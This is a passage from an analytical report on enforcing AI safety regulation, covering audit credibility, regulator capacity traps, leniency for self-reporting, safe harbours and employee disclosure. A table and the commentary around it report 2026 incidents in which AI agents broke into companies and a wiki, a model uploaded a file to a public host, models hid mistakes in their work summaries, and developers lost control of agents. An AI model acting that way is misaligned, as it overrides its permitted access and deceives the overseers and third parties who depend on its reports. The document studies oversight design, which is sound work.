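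This result depends on the assumption that every audit costs the same. Suppose instead that each additional audit is harder to staff than the last, so the marginal audit costs 4*q*. At *q* = 0.25, that cost is still 1 and concealment is still 5 per cent. When the larger penalty halves *q*, the marginal audit costs only 0.5, and concealment falls to 2.5 per cent. Rising costs are probably the better assumption for a regulator that has to find scarce specialists.

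The credibility of a promise to audit also depends on whether the regulator gains from the penalty. In *Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz 2005), an employer can withhold pay *t* from a worker it catches shirking. If checking costs the employer *c* and working costs the worker *e*, the worker shirks with probability *c*/*t* and the employer checks with probability *e*/*t*. Doubling *t* halves both probabilities, and shirking falls because the employer saves more by catching a shirker. A regulator that kept its fines would have a similar motive to check, though it might then pursue violations that bring in large fines over dangerous ones.

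Legislators who raise a fine but let the agency decide how much to spend on audits may therefore get fewer audits. In a working paper for the US Treasury that reviewed models of tax enforcement, Janet McCubbin concluded that tax policymakers and administrators may need to coordinate closely.

### How the auditor became a player

Early economic models of tax evasion took the audit probability as given. In those models, a higher penalty or a better chance of detection always increased compliance. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) objected that looking only at the taxpayer's decision is too narrow and can lead to unhelpful policy. They treated non-compliance as an interaction in which the tax agency also responds to what taxpayers do.

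A government can commit to a total audit budget by publishing it, but it is harder to commit to how it will divide the budget among cases, because outsiders cannot easily verify the division. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) showed that such a government can still do as well as one with full commitment. It does so by delegating authority over audits to a manager and rewarding the manager by a simple scheme based only on the totals that outsiders can verify. It usually does worse if it keeps control of the details.

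Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied a principal (the party that sets the terms) that can redesign the whole contract but cannot promise to audit. The contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. Khalil found that the principal audits more often than it would if it could commit, and must trade efficiency against non-compliance. In the simple inspection game, lack of commitment barely changes the number of audits, but Khalil's result suggests that it could make enforcement more expensive.

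Strausz explains why random audits are particularly hard to promise credibly. A court can check whether an audit took place, but neither the court nor the agent can easily check whether the principal used the agreed probability. Many real contracts therefore permit checks without setting how often they will happen, and the EU's AI Act does the same for model evaluations.

Much of the standard theory leaves out these difficulties. According to *Mediated audits*, both major textbooks on contract theory deal almost exclusively with full commitment. The loss from a lack of commitment can be measured, at least where a regulator has a long record of audits. Edoardo Di Porto and colleagues fitted a model of strategic auditing to Italian data and calculated the loss from actual, decentralised enforcement compared with a simulated policy of commitment. Nobody has enough audits of frontier AI developers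 to make the same calculation for them.

### The capacity trap

A regulator that is willing to audit can still fail to do so because it lacks staff, money or access. The developers it oversees may not be able to tell whether it is unwilling or unable, and the difference matters less to them than how likely they are to be audited.

Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, studies a firm that is unsure which of two kinds of inspector it faces. A constrained inspector can only audit at a fixed low rate. A functioning inspector chooses low or high effort, and high effort makes an audit more likely but not certain. The firm sees whether each audit happens. Some firms always comply, while others break the rules if they would gain from it.

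Each period without an audit makes the developer think it more likely that the regulator is constrained. Suppose a developer thinks its regulator is equally likely to be constrained or working at full effort. A constrained regulator audits with probability 0.05 a year, and one at full effort audits with probability 0.6. The developer then expects an audit with probability 0.325, which is above the 0.25 that deters concealment in the inspection game.

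Then a year passes without an audit. A constrained regulator would produce such a year with probability 0.95 and a functioning one with probability 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the regulator is constrained is now

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.70.

The developer now expects an audit with probability 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.6, or about 0.21, which is too low to deter it if it looks only one year ahead. Yet the regulator may be functioning and trying as hard as it can, since four in ten functioning regulators would also have failed to carry out an audit.

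Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and failed deterrence a capacity trap. The functioning inspector keeps trying as hard as it can because it knows that the firm is now likely to violate, which makes an audit more valuable. But it cannot do more, and the firm discounts its effort because it doubts that the inspector has the means to audit. Another period without an audit increases that doubt.

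In a two-period example that Lukyanov solves exactly, a single missed audit leads every firm that is free to violate to do so. The missed audit raises the firm's belief that the inspector is constrained from 72 to 89 per cent and lowers the audit probability it expects from 20 to 13 per cent. The probability of an undetected violation is 83 per cent after a missed audit, compared with 12 per cent after an audit that finds nothing.

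The general result holds only under several conditions. Even at low effort, a functioning inspector must audit more often than a constrained one, or an absence of audits would not be reliable evidence that the inspector is constrained. The constrained inspector's audit rate must be too low to deter a violation, and the functioning inspector's highest rate must be high enough to deter one. An audit must be worth its cost when a violation is certain. The inspector must also not be too confident that the firm always complies. In the model, a detected violation ends the relationship, whereas an AI developer would normally pay a fine and carry on.

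Under these conditions, a long enough silence leads to the trap in every equilibrium, but the silence required can be very long. In one of Lukyanov's examples, the proof requires 61 missed audits in a row if the players value next period's payoff half as much as this period's, and 575 if they value it 90 per cent as much. Silences of these lengths guarantee the trap, but it could start sooner. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem alone about an agency that has existed for five years, and the direction of learning is more useful than these thresholds.

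### What a guaranteed minimum changes

The trap depends on how badly a constrained regulator could perform. Lukyanov compares systems with the same average audit rate at full effort but different gaps between the two kinds of regulator. Raising the minimum rate and lowering the maximum makes each missed audit less informative, so expected enforcement falls more slowly while no audits occur.

The table continues the example. In each column, the regulator is equally likely to have the lower or the higher rate, and the average rate at the start is 0.325.

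| Years without an audit | Expected audit probability, rates of 0.05 or 0.6 | Rates of 0.2 or 0.45 | Rates of 0.25 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.246 | 0.29 |

A minimum of 0.2 keeps the developer's estimate above 0.25 for three silent years instead of none. A minimum of 0.25 keeps it there permanently, because even the worst regulator then audits often enough. The minimum has to reach the rate that deters concealment to remove the trap completely, since a lower one only delays it.

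A higher minimum is not always worth having. Lukyanov shows that it reduces expected social losses if, among other conditions, detecting a violation prevents enough harm to justify both the audit and ending the relationship. In his worked example, it lowers losses over two periods only from 12.96 to 12.94. The two systems may also cost different amounts to build, since extra capacity may be cheaper to add at a well-staffed agency than at a struggling one.

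### What a regulator loses by binding itself

A regulator that commits to its audits in advance gains deterrence but cannot respond fully to what it learns later. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) examines this tradeoff in the supervision of American accountants. They mostly reviewed one another's work until a 2002 law created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

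The model contrasts the two systems. Under judgment, a reviewer gets a private clue about whether an accountant has approved a bad project, then decides how hard to check. Under commitment, the reviewer gets no clue and commits to how hard it will check before the accountant decides how hard to work. The results depend on two ratios: the reviewer's loss from a bad project relative to its cost of checking, and the accountant's penalty relative to its cost of effort. Setting both ratios to 0.8 gives these figures.

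| System | Chance that the reviewer catches a wrong approval | Chance that the accountant spots a bad project | Reviewer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment with no clue | 37% | 15% | 0.278 |
| Commitment | 48% | 19% | 0.272 |
| Judgment with a perfect clue | 80% | 32% | 0.163 |

The last column adds the losses from bad projects to the cost of checking. When the reviewer gets no clue, commitment is only slightly better than judgment. In the inspection game, commitment removed four-fifths of the total cost because a tiny increase in the audit probability stopped concealment entirely, but here the accountant's effort responds gradually. If the reviewer learns either the truth or nothing, judgment is better when the reviewer learns the truth more than about 5 per cent of the time.

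Gao and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. They also show that, for this all-or-nothing clue, the threshold rises when checking is more expensive or penalties are stronger. AI audits are expensive, which favours commitment, but AI developers face small penalties, which favours judgment.

Gao and colleagues find that, under judgment, a larger penalty leads the reviewer to check less, as in the inspection game, but the accountant still works harder. When its suspicion falls slightly, the reviewer reduces its checks slightly rather than dropping them altogether.

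However, the paper assumes that the reviewer always acts in the interest of investors. Accountants who review one another may go easy on a firm that will soon review them, a problem the paper leaves to future work. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its next visit has a similar reason to be lenient.

Real systems mix the two approaches, and so could an AI regulator. It could bind itself to a minimum number of audits at each developer but keep discretion over whether to add more and what to examine in each one. It could then add an audit after a tip from an employee, but could not go below the minimum because a developer had done well in earlier audits.

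### Ways to bind a regulator

The most direct way to make the promise believable is to set a minimum audit frequency in law. Anyone can count the audits, and a regulator that falls short has broken the law. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) lists checks required by statute among the settings where it is realistic to assume commitment. But a law can fix the number of audits more easily than their quality. Strausz points out that the effectiveness of a check may depend on effort that nobody else can observe. If a busy regulator met its quota with quick visits that found only 20 per cent of concealed hazards, it would have to audit every period to deter the developer in the example.

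The regulator also loses the freedom to move its staff. Its best people might have to finish a routine audit at one developer in the week after a serious incident at another. The law could allow postponements, but a regulator that wants to save money would find reasons to postpone. A better exception would let it delay an audit by a few months but not cancel it.

Protected funding reduces the regulator's temptation to skip audits. If the regulator cannot spend its audit money on anything else, it saves nothing by skipping one. In the inspection game, cutting the cost of an audit to the regulator from 1 to 0.1 reduces concealment from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, even if the regulator makes no promise. The public still pays the full cost, and the legislature can no longer move the money to a more urgent problem. Funding also has to last for several years to be credible, since developers will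 consider next year's budget as well as this year's. The agency must also be able to use the money to hire qualified staff, or the audits will not happen.

A government could delegate the decision to audit to an independent office. In the inspection game, if the head of that office valued each finding at 100 instead of 25, concealment would fall to 1.25 per cent. The government would have to accept audits that it considered a waste of money, because the office deters developers by being keener to audit than the government is. Paying the office for each finding would backfire for the same reason that paying bounties to private auditors would. In Melumad and Mookherjee's model, the manager is responsible for the audit programme's overall results, which is closer to what an AI audit office would need.

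The legislature should probably keep control of the penalties. Severe penalties can make up for rare checks, and in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, an enforcer that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers to combine the two. A planner who takes that harm into account prefers milder penalties and more detection.

A public lottery for audit dates can deal with Strausz's problem that nobody can check a probability, without revealing the dates in advance. At the start of the year, the regulator chooses a long secret number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it. A public event that nobody controls, such as a state lottery draw, then supplies a second number, and a published formula turns the two numbers into audit dates. The regulator cannot steer the result because it committed to its number before the draw, and the developer cannot work out the dates because it does not know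 the secret number. At the end of the year, the regulator reveals that number, and anyone can check whether it audited on the right dates.

By design, the lottery prevents the regulator from quietly dropping an audit date that turns out to be inconvenient, politically or otherwise. But it can also force the regulator to audit a developer in a month when its most important model is not yet ready to test. Extra audits outside the lottery would restore some flexibility. The lottery does not affect how thorough an audit is, and if the secret leaked, the schedule would become predictable.

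The last device is a published record of all audits, including those that found nothing. It limits the regulator's discretion least, because the regulator only has to show what it did. Lukyanov notes that observers can't learn about capacity from a list of enforcement findings alone, since it omits clean audits. With only that list, they can't distinguish a regulator that has deterred every violation from one that has stopped auditing.

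With a full record, developers can learn from one another's audits. Suppose six developers face the regulator in the capacity example, which audits each of them independently with probability 0.05 if it is constrained and 0.6 if it is functioning. If the record shows that three were audited this year, the other three can be 99 per cent sure that the regulator is functioning. If it shows no audits, all six can be 99 per cent sure that it is constrained. Publishing a full record therefore greatly helps a regulator that does its job but badly hurts one that cannot, which may explain some reluctance to publish.

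### Staff and political control of AI bodies

An AI regulator needs few people. Suppose there are six frontier developers, and a team of six specialists can complete two thorough audits a year. If each audit finds 40 per cent of concealed hazards, deterrence in the example requires auditing each developer with a probability of 0.5 a year. That means three audits a year, which would take nine specialists. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest price for a moderate-assurance audit, the three audits would cost $3 million.

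A staff this small is also fragile. If three of the nine left for jobs at AI companies, the rest could do only two audits a year, and the audit probability would fall to 0.33, too low to deter a developer that knew about the departures. A developer that did not know would have to guess the agency's capacity, and a year without a visit would strongly affect its guess. The agency's total headcount is a poor measure of this danger, because most of its staff may write guidance, set standards or answer ministers' questions. Developers need to know how many audits the agency can complete when one team is busy with an incident.

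A regulator can also be limited by its legal powers. Lukyanov's constrained inspector may lack access to information as well as resources. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models with the developers' cooperation, but more staff would not let them audit a company that refused. A legal right of access would raise such an institute's minimum audit rate more than a larger budget would.

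A promise to audit is also harder to believe if a new administration can drop it. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share the results of safety tests with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and later that year the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither change needed a vote in Congress. A developer deciding whether to conceal a hazard for three years has to consider who will be in charge by then, because a promise that rests on an executive order may not last that long.

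Existing and proposed audit regimes differ in how much they depend on a regulator's will. In Illinois, developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028, so the state cannot save money by skipping the audit. The doubt is whether the state will enforce the requirement. Only the Attorney General can act if a developer misses its audit or buys a superficial one, and suing a rich company over a $1 million penalty may look like a poor use of the office's lawyers. If the Attorney General never sued, developers would learn that they could ignore the requirement, as they would if a government inspector never visited.

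The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to report every six months, whatever officials wanted. But the Commerce Department's Under Secretary would decide whether to order extra assessments, and would serve in an administration that might also want the company's help with its economic or military plans. A list of incidents that automatically required an assessment would make the threat of extra assessments more believable, but it would also force the Under Secretary to order some that were not worth doing.

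The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations, so an American developer might reasonably wonder whether an evaluation would go ahead during a dispute over tariffs. Nothing in the AI Act would reveal that the Commission had dropped an evaluation for political reasons. The Commission could commit itself without new legislation by announcing a minimum number of evaluations a year and publishing how many it had completed, which would make breaking the promise embarrassing, though still legal.

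New regulators have a particular reason to audit a developer early. In the capacity example, a developer that initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the regulator is constrained lowers that estimate to 8 per cent after an audit. It then takes four consecutive years without an audit, rather than one, for the developer's expected audit probability to fall below 0.25. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has the opposite incentive, to hold inspections back, but everyone already knows how many it has. The AI Office, whose enforcement powers date only from August 2026, still has to show developers what it can do. An early evaluation would make it more credible even if it did not publish the findings, as long as other developers learned that the evaluation had taken place.

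## When audits lead developers to report hazards

If a developer reports a hazard, the regulator can act before an audit would have found it. But a developer that comes forward risks bad publicity, lawsuits and a fine, and gives up whatever it would have gained from staying silent. Audits lead developers to report hazards only if the risk of getting caught outweighs all of these drawbacks.

### The reporting condition

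In the deterrence condition, concealment is worth *g* − *qd*(*g* + *f*) on average, where *g* is the gain from silence, *f* the loss if caught and *qd* the chance of getting caught, while reporting is worth zero. If reporting has a cost of its own, *s*, it is worth −*s* instead, and the developer reports when

*s* ≤ *q* × *d* × (*g* + *f*) − *g*.

The cost *s* includes publicity, lawsuits, any reduced penalty for developers that self-report, and any delay not already included in *g*. With the earlier values of 10 for *g*, 40 for *f* and 0.8 for *d*, an audit probability of 0.25 makes the right-hand side zero, so the developer reports only if *s* is zero. At an audit probability of 0.5, it reports if *s* is at most 10.

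| Audit probability *q* | Highest reporting cost the developer accepts, *d* = 0.8 | The same, *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never reports | Never reports |
| 0.25 | 0 | Never reports |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 |

A regulator that audits just often enough to satisfy the deterrence condition therefore leaves no margin. One unpleasant news story that lowered the developer's payoff by 1 would be enough to keep it from reporting a hazard.

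### Why leniency depends on audits

Leniency means a smaller penalty, or none, for a developer that self-reports. Without it, a developer that reports would lose 40, the same as one caught in an audit. The reporting condition would then hold only if *qd* were 1, so a developer with any chance of escaping detection would stay silent.

If the regulator waives the penalty and reporting has no other cost, an audit probability of 0.25 is enough. If publicity still costs the developer 5, the audit probability has to be at least 0.375. But if the regulator never audits, the right-hand side is −10, so even a complete waiver won't lead developers to report, and the regulator would have to pay them at least 10 for each report.

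Illinois offers no discount for self-reporting. Suppose a developer violates its safety framework and causes an incident that it has to report. If it reports, the fine could be $1 million. If it stays silent and gets caught, a court might count two violations and impose the maximum for each, $4 million in total. The developer reports only if the chance of getting caught is at least (*s* + *g*)/(*f* + *g*), where the fines in millions of dollars are *s* = 1 for reporting and *f* = 4 for getting caught.

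| Gain from silence *g* | Chance of getting caught needed for a report |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| $1 million | 40% |
| $10 million | 79% |
| $100 million | 97% |

If an honest report would delay a flagship model, *g* could easily exceed $10 million. The fines alone would then rarely lead the developer to report a hazard, so its main reason to report would have to be fear for its reputation.

### How self-reports save audits

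*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a standard model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. In this model, self-reporting helps because the authorities spend nothing on detecting people who report. Those people also pay a smaller fine for certain instead of risking a larger one, which is better for anyone who dislikes risk.

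Under their approach, the fine for reporting is slightly lower than the expected fine for staying silent. In the AI example with an audit probability of 0.5, concealing a hazard costs the developer 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average. Reporting costs it 10 in lost gains plus the fine, so a fine just under 10 is low enough to make it report. The developer's expected loss from having a hazard is still almost 20, so it has nearly as much reason as before to prevent one. A complete waiver would also make it report, but would cut the expected loss to 10. A larger discount than necessary can therefore make developers more careless.

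The saving would probably be smaller for AI than in Kaplow and Shavell's model, because a developer that reports nothing may have nothing to report, and the regulator cannot tell whether it is hiding a hazard. Suppose a regulator audits each of ten developers with a probability of 0.5, for an average of five audits. If four developers have hazards and report them, the regulator still has to audit the other six at the same rate, for an average of three audits. An evaluation of an American environmental policy, *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), similarly concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but does not eliminate them, because the agency still needs a credible deterrent.

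Arun Malik's 1993 article on regulating pollution that varies by chance identifies a cost of self-reporting. The regulator audits less often but punishes more often, because every firm that admits a violation pays a fine. Whether this saves money depends on how expensive punishment is. If a regulator has to sue a large AI developer to collect each fine, punishing might cost more than auditing.

Lower fines can increase compliance. *Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) models firms that have to report whether they meet a pollution standard. The regulator can order a firm that admits a violation to correct it. A high fine for the violation gives firms a reason to lie, and the regulator cannot order a correction until it discovers the lie. Under plausible conditions, a lower fine leads to more honest reports and therefore more corrections.

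This suggests that AI developers should face a mild penalty for having a hazard and a severe one for hiding it. The Illinois Act instead sets the same maximum penalty for violating a safety framework and for failing to report an incident.

### Whom to audit after a report

A regulator that receives reports can use them to decide whom to audit. Robert Townsend analysed this kind of decision in a 1979 model of lending, in which only the borrower knows how much a project has earned unless the lender pays to check. The lender checks only borrowers who say they cannot repay in full, since nobody gains by pretending to have earned more. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that checking such claims at random can be cheaper than checking all of them, and that the auditor should reward people it finds to be honest.

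In both models, audits target claims that benefit the person making them. An AI developer benefits from claiming that it has no hazards to report, so the regulator should mainly audit developers that report none.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which people receive 1 if they report a low type and 2 if they report a high type, and someone who falsely reports a high type pays 4 if audited. A false high report is worth 2 − 4*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that a high report is audited. An honest low report is worth 1, so lying is profitable only if *p* is below 0.25. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a low type, so auditing low reports would waste money.

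When *p* is exactly 0.25, people with a low type gain equally from honesty and lying. Das and colleagues assume that these people do whatever is worst for the auditor, so the auditor has to set *p* slightly higher. An AI regulator would be wise to leave a similar margin, because it can only guess how much a developer gains from silence.

The paper also allows the auditor to adjust its plan after seeing everyone's reports, but finds no advantage in doing so. This result assumes a population large enough that one person's report does not change the overall pattern. With six frontier developers, one developer's unexpected failure to report would change it a great deal.

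A regulator that reads an alarming incident report will naturally want to audit the developer that sent it. But an audit takes up the developer's staff time and may reveal other problems. Let *k* be this cost to the developer, *q*₀ the audit probability if it stays silent, and *q*₁ the probability if it reports. The reporting condition becomes

*s* ≤ *q*₀ × *d* × (*g* + *f*) − *g* − (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *k*.

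The table uses the earlier values and an audit probability of 0.5 for developers that stay silent.

| Audit probability after a report | Highest reporting cost accepted, *k* = 15 | The same, *k* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | Never reports |

If every report leads to an audit that costs the developer 25, the developer will not report hazards, even if reporting has no other cost. Requiring a full audit after each disclosed incident could therefore lead developers to disclose fewer incidents.

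Exempting developers from audits when they report a hazard would encourage reports, but a developer could then disclose a minor hazard to avoid an audit that would have found a major one. The regulator could instead keep the chance of a full audit the same for everyone, and limit its follow-up after a report to checking whether the developer has fixed that hazard. The regulator needs to commit to this limit in advance, because once it has a worrying report, it will want to investigate further.

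### Why silence need not mean bad news

In theory, companies might disclose bad news without any audits. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose each developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. It can prove its score at no cost but cannot fake one. If all developers stayed silent, customers would assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would disclose. Customers would then assume that the silent ones averaged 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. This process, known as unravelling, would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to disclose.

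Ronald Dye replied in 1985 that outsiders may not know whether a company has any information to disclose. A developer that has not measured its safety stays silent because it has nothing to disclose, so a developer with a bad score can also stay silent and pretend it has not measured its safety either.

If the chance that a developer knows its score is *p*, developers hide scores below

100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

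At *p* = 0.75, the cut-off is about 33. Half of the silent developers have no score to disclose, and customers assume they average 50. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. The average across all silent developers is therefore about 33, so a developer who scores higher gains by disclosing.

| Chance that a developer knows its score | Scores it hides |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
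| 75% | Below 33 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 100% | None |

Outsiders have the same difficulty with AI incidents. OpenAI apparently took about seven months to notice that one of its models had uploaded a file to a public host. During those months, nobody outside the company could have told whether it was unaware of the upload or concealing it.

An auditor could therefore encourage disclosure without finding any hazards itself. If it confirmed which tests a developer had run and which alerts its staff had read, the developer could no longer pretend to have learned nothing. In the table, the cut-off falls from 33 to 9 when the chance that the developer knows its score rises from 75 to 99 per cent. A developer could respond by running fewer tests, so that it really did know less.

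Unravelling also requires customers to be suspicious when a seller stays silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, because sellers delay or bury bad news, disclose selectively, or make products hard to compare. In the paper's experiment, participants could delegate decisions to AI systems of varying quality. Without information about each system, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. This suggests that buyers may be less sceptical than the theory requires, although the experiment did not include sellers choosing to stay silent.

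Telling participants each system's accuracy helped them avoid bad systems, even though it left out another aspect of quality. For AI safety, a short standard disclosure required of every developer might help outsiders more than long voluntary reports on subjects each company chooses.

### What happened when regulators rewarded self-reports

Much of the evidence on leniency comes from the 1995 Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the policy, the EPA reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a facility discloses after a documented self-audit and corrects within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*).

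Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that organisations were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits the reporting condition, in which enforcement makes silence riskier and immunity makes reporting safer.

Another study, *Corporate self policing and the environment*, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy in a two-year period with 551 randomly chosen companies whose violations were discovered in other ways. But regulators probably discovered many of the comparison group's violations through inspections. If so, that group had unusually high inspection rates, which could hide a real effect.

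The companies in that study mostly disclosed violations of reporting rules, not more serious violations of emissions limits or permits. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA detected itself, and also found that the typical self-audited violation was relatively minor. The paper therefore questions the EPA's claim that the policy was a success.

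Reports of minor problems still have some value, because a missing document can hide a serious problem. But a regulator that measures honesty by the number of disclosures will encourage companies to report trivial problems. An AI regulator should compare how severe the hazards developers report are with how severe the hazards its own audits find are. If audits keep finding worse hazards, leniency is not getting developers to report the most serious ones.

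*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied what happened after facilities committed to police themselves under the policy. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities that already had clean records, but there was no evidence of either among facilities with worse records.

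They argue that joining such a programme is a reliable sign of a good company only if a bad company would lose too much by joining. But the more lenient a regulator is towards companies that report hazards, the less a report reveals about a company's honesty. A lenient AI regulator should therefore value reports for the hazards they reveal, and rely on a developer's past audits to decide how far to trust it.

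In a randomised experiment in Norway, Kjetil Telle (2013) found signs that firms under-reported violations when they audited themselves. If a regulator replaced its visits with self-audits, recorded violations might therefore fall without any improvement in firms' conduct.

### Protected reporting in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States gives people much less to fear from reporting their mistakes. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. A pilot or air traffic controller who makes a mistake can send NASA a confidential report, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. If the FAA later learns of an inadvertent violation from another source, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

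Pilots and controllers have reason to trust this system because the agency that receives their reports cannot punish them, and the agency that can has promised not to use the reports to do so. They send in tens of thousands of reports a year, which suggests that people will admit many mistakes when doing so carries little risk of punishment. The share of incidents that goes unreported cannot be determined from that number alone.

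Aviation's confidential reporting system would be harder to copy for AI companies. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had sent an anonymous report. A pilot's mistake is also usually over by the time it is reported, while an AI developer may still be running the dangerous model. The recipient would therefore need the power to pass on reports of urgent hazards, which would weaken the promise of confidentiality.

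*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system designed for AI. Developers would report incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards to the government, other participating developers and independent experts. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details about how developers build and use their models.

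The proposal also gives developers a reason to take part, because only those that contribute information would receive it from others. If that access were worth 3 to a developer, it would accept a reporting cost 3 higher than before. The incentive would probably be weakest for the most advanced developer, which has the least to learn from others. A developer could also qualify by contributing only harmless cases, so audits would still have to check whether its contributions were complete.

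### Safe harbours for developers and for evaluators

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from penalties or lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. It could make leniency predictable for developers by writing that leniency into law. This would matter most to companies that have seen the California Attorney General build a case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. If the legal risk lowers a developer's payoff from reporting by 8, the audit probability has to rise from 0.25 to 0.45 before the developer reports.

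The EPA's conditions are a useful starting point. The company has to find the violation itself, disclose it promptly and correct it within 60 days. Sixty days would be too long for a dangerous flaw in an AI model that the developer may replace within weeks. Regulators could instead require the developer to contain the hazard within days and agree on a later date for a permanent repair.

The safe harbour should also exclude hazards that an outsider has already asked about. Otherwise, a developer could report a hazard hours after a journalist asked about it and still claim leniency.

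The protection should cover penalties for what the developer reports, but not claims by those it harmed. If the developer's agents break into another company, that company should still be able to sue. This would keep *s* above zero for the most damaging incidents, so the regulator would need more frequent audits, or a larger penalty for not reporting, to get developers to report them.

Outside evaluators need a different kind of protection, because a developer might sue them or close their accounts for probing its systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours for third-party evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. Brundage and colleagues would limit such safe harbours to good-faith research and audits that follow established best practices, to avoid leaving a gap in liability.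 Protecting evaluators also encourages developers to report hazards, because when more people are looking for a hazard, someone else is more likely to disclose it first.

### Who disclosed what in 2026

The incidents of 2026 reached the public in different ways.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to a public host | October 2025 | Apparently 25 May 2026 | OpenAI published it in September |
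| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki site | Spring 2026 | Before Reuters reported it | Reuters reported it in September |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May 2026 | Unclear | Google disclosed it in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired |
| GPT-5.6 models hide mistakes in their work summaries | During training | 9 July | OpenAI published it on 16 September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | July | Hugging Face noticed the break-in, and OpenAI later published an account |
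| Anthropic's Claude breaks into three organisations | During earlier evaluations | During a review of 141,000 runs | Anthropic reported it in July |
| OpenAI loses control of agents more than 80 times, according to California | During testing | Before it told the state | California's complaint on 16 November gave the number |

The public first learned of Anthropic's break-ins, the file upload and the misleading summaries from the developer, but learned of the German wiki case and the figure of more than 80 losses of control from other sources. Google and OpenAI described the Gemini and Hugging Face break-ins only after outsiders had asked about them or noticed them.

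These dates are weak evidence of motive. OpenAI disclosed the misleading summaries 69 days after discovering them. It may have been checking the finding, holding it to publish with other cases, or trying to avoid bad publicity. Google's four-month gap was concealment only if Google knew about the break-ins during that time and had a duty to report them.

The timing of Anthropic's disclosure is equally ambiguous. The Hugging Face attack had just shown that outsiders could discover break-ins by AI agents, and several developers had used the same contractor, Irregular, for their tests. After the attack, a company that had been hiding an incident would have had more reason to report it, but a company unaware of any incident would also have had good reason to check its old records and report what it found.

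A better test of motive would use internal records that show when an employee first recognised the incident, who learned of it next, and why the company chose its publication date. None of the seven questions in the outside investigation at OpenAI concerned these decisions. A future auditor could ask for the records without access to the model.

Like any set of published reports, the table also cannot show how many incidents stayed hidden.

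### What employees know and whether they will say it

Employees can expose concealment even when no auditor visits. Suppose 20 people know about a hazard, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If audits alone give a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the combined chance is about 47 per cent, and the developer accepts a reporting cost of 13, compared with zero under audits alone.

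If only five people know, the combined chance falls to 28 per cent and the acceptable cost falls to about 4. A developer can therefore weaken the threat by telling fewer people. In practice, employees' decisions are also not independent, because colleagues share a manager, a culture and often a financial interest in the company.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why staff withhold information from outside reviewers. They may fear retaliation or breaking confidentiality agreements they have signed, or they may believe that speaking up will change nothing. They may also want to protect their pay, and a group can keep a "code of silence" when everyone in it benefits from a launch or a rising share price.

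Legal risk can discourage a whole company from disclosing hazards, because a review that shows managers knew about a possible harm and did nothing could help prove negligence in a later lawsuit. Company lawyers may therefore advise staff to answer reviewers' questions narrowly, without telling them to lie.

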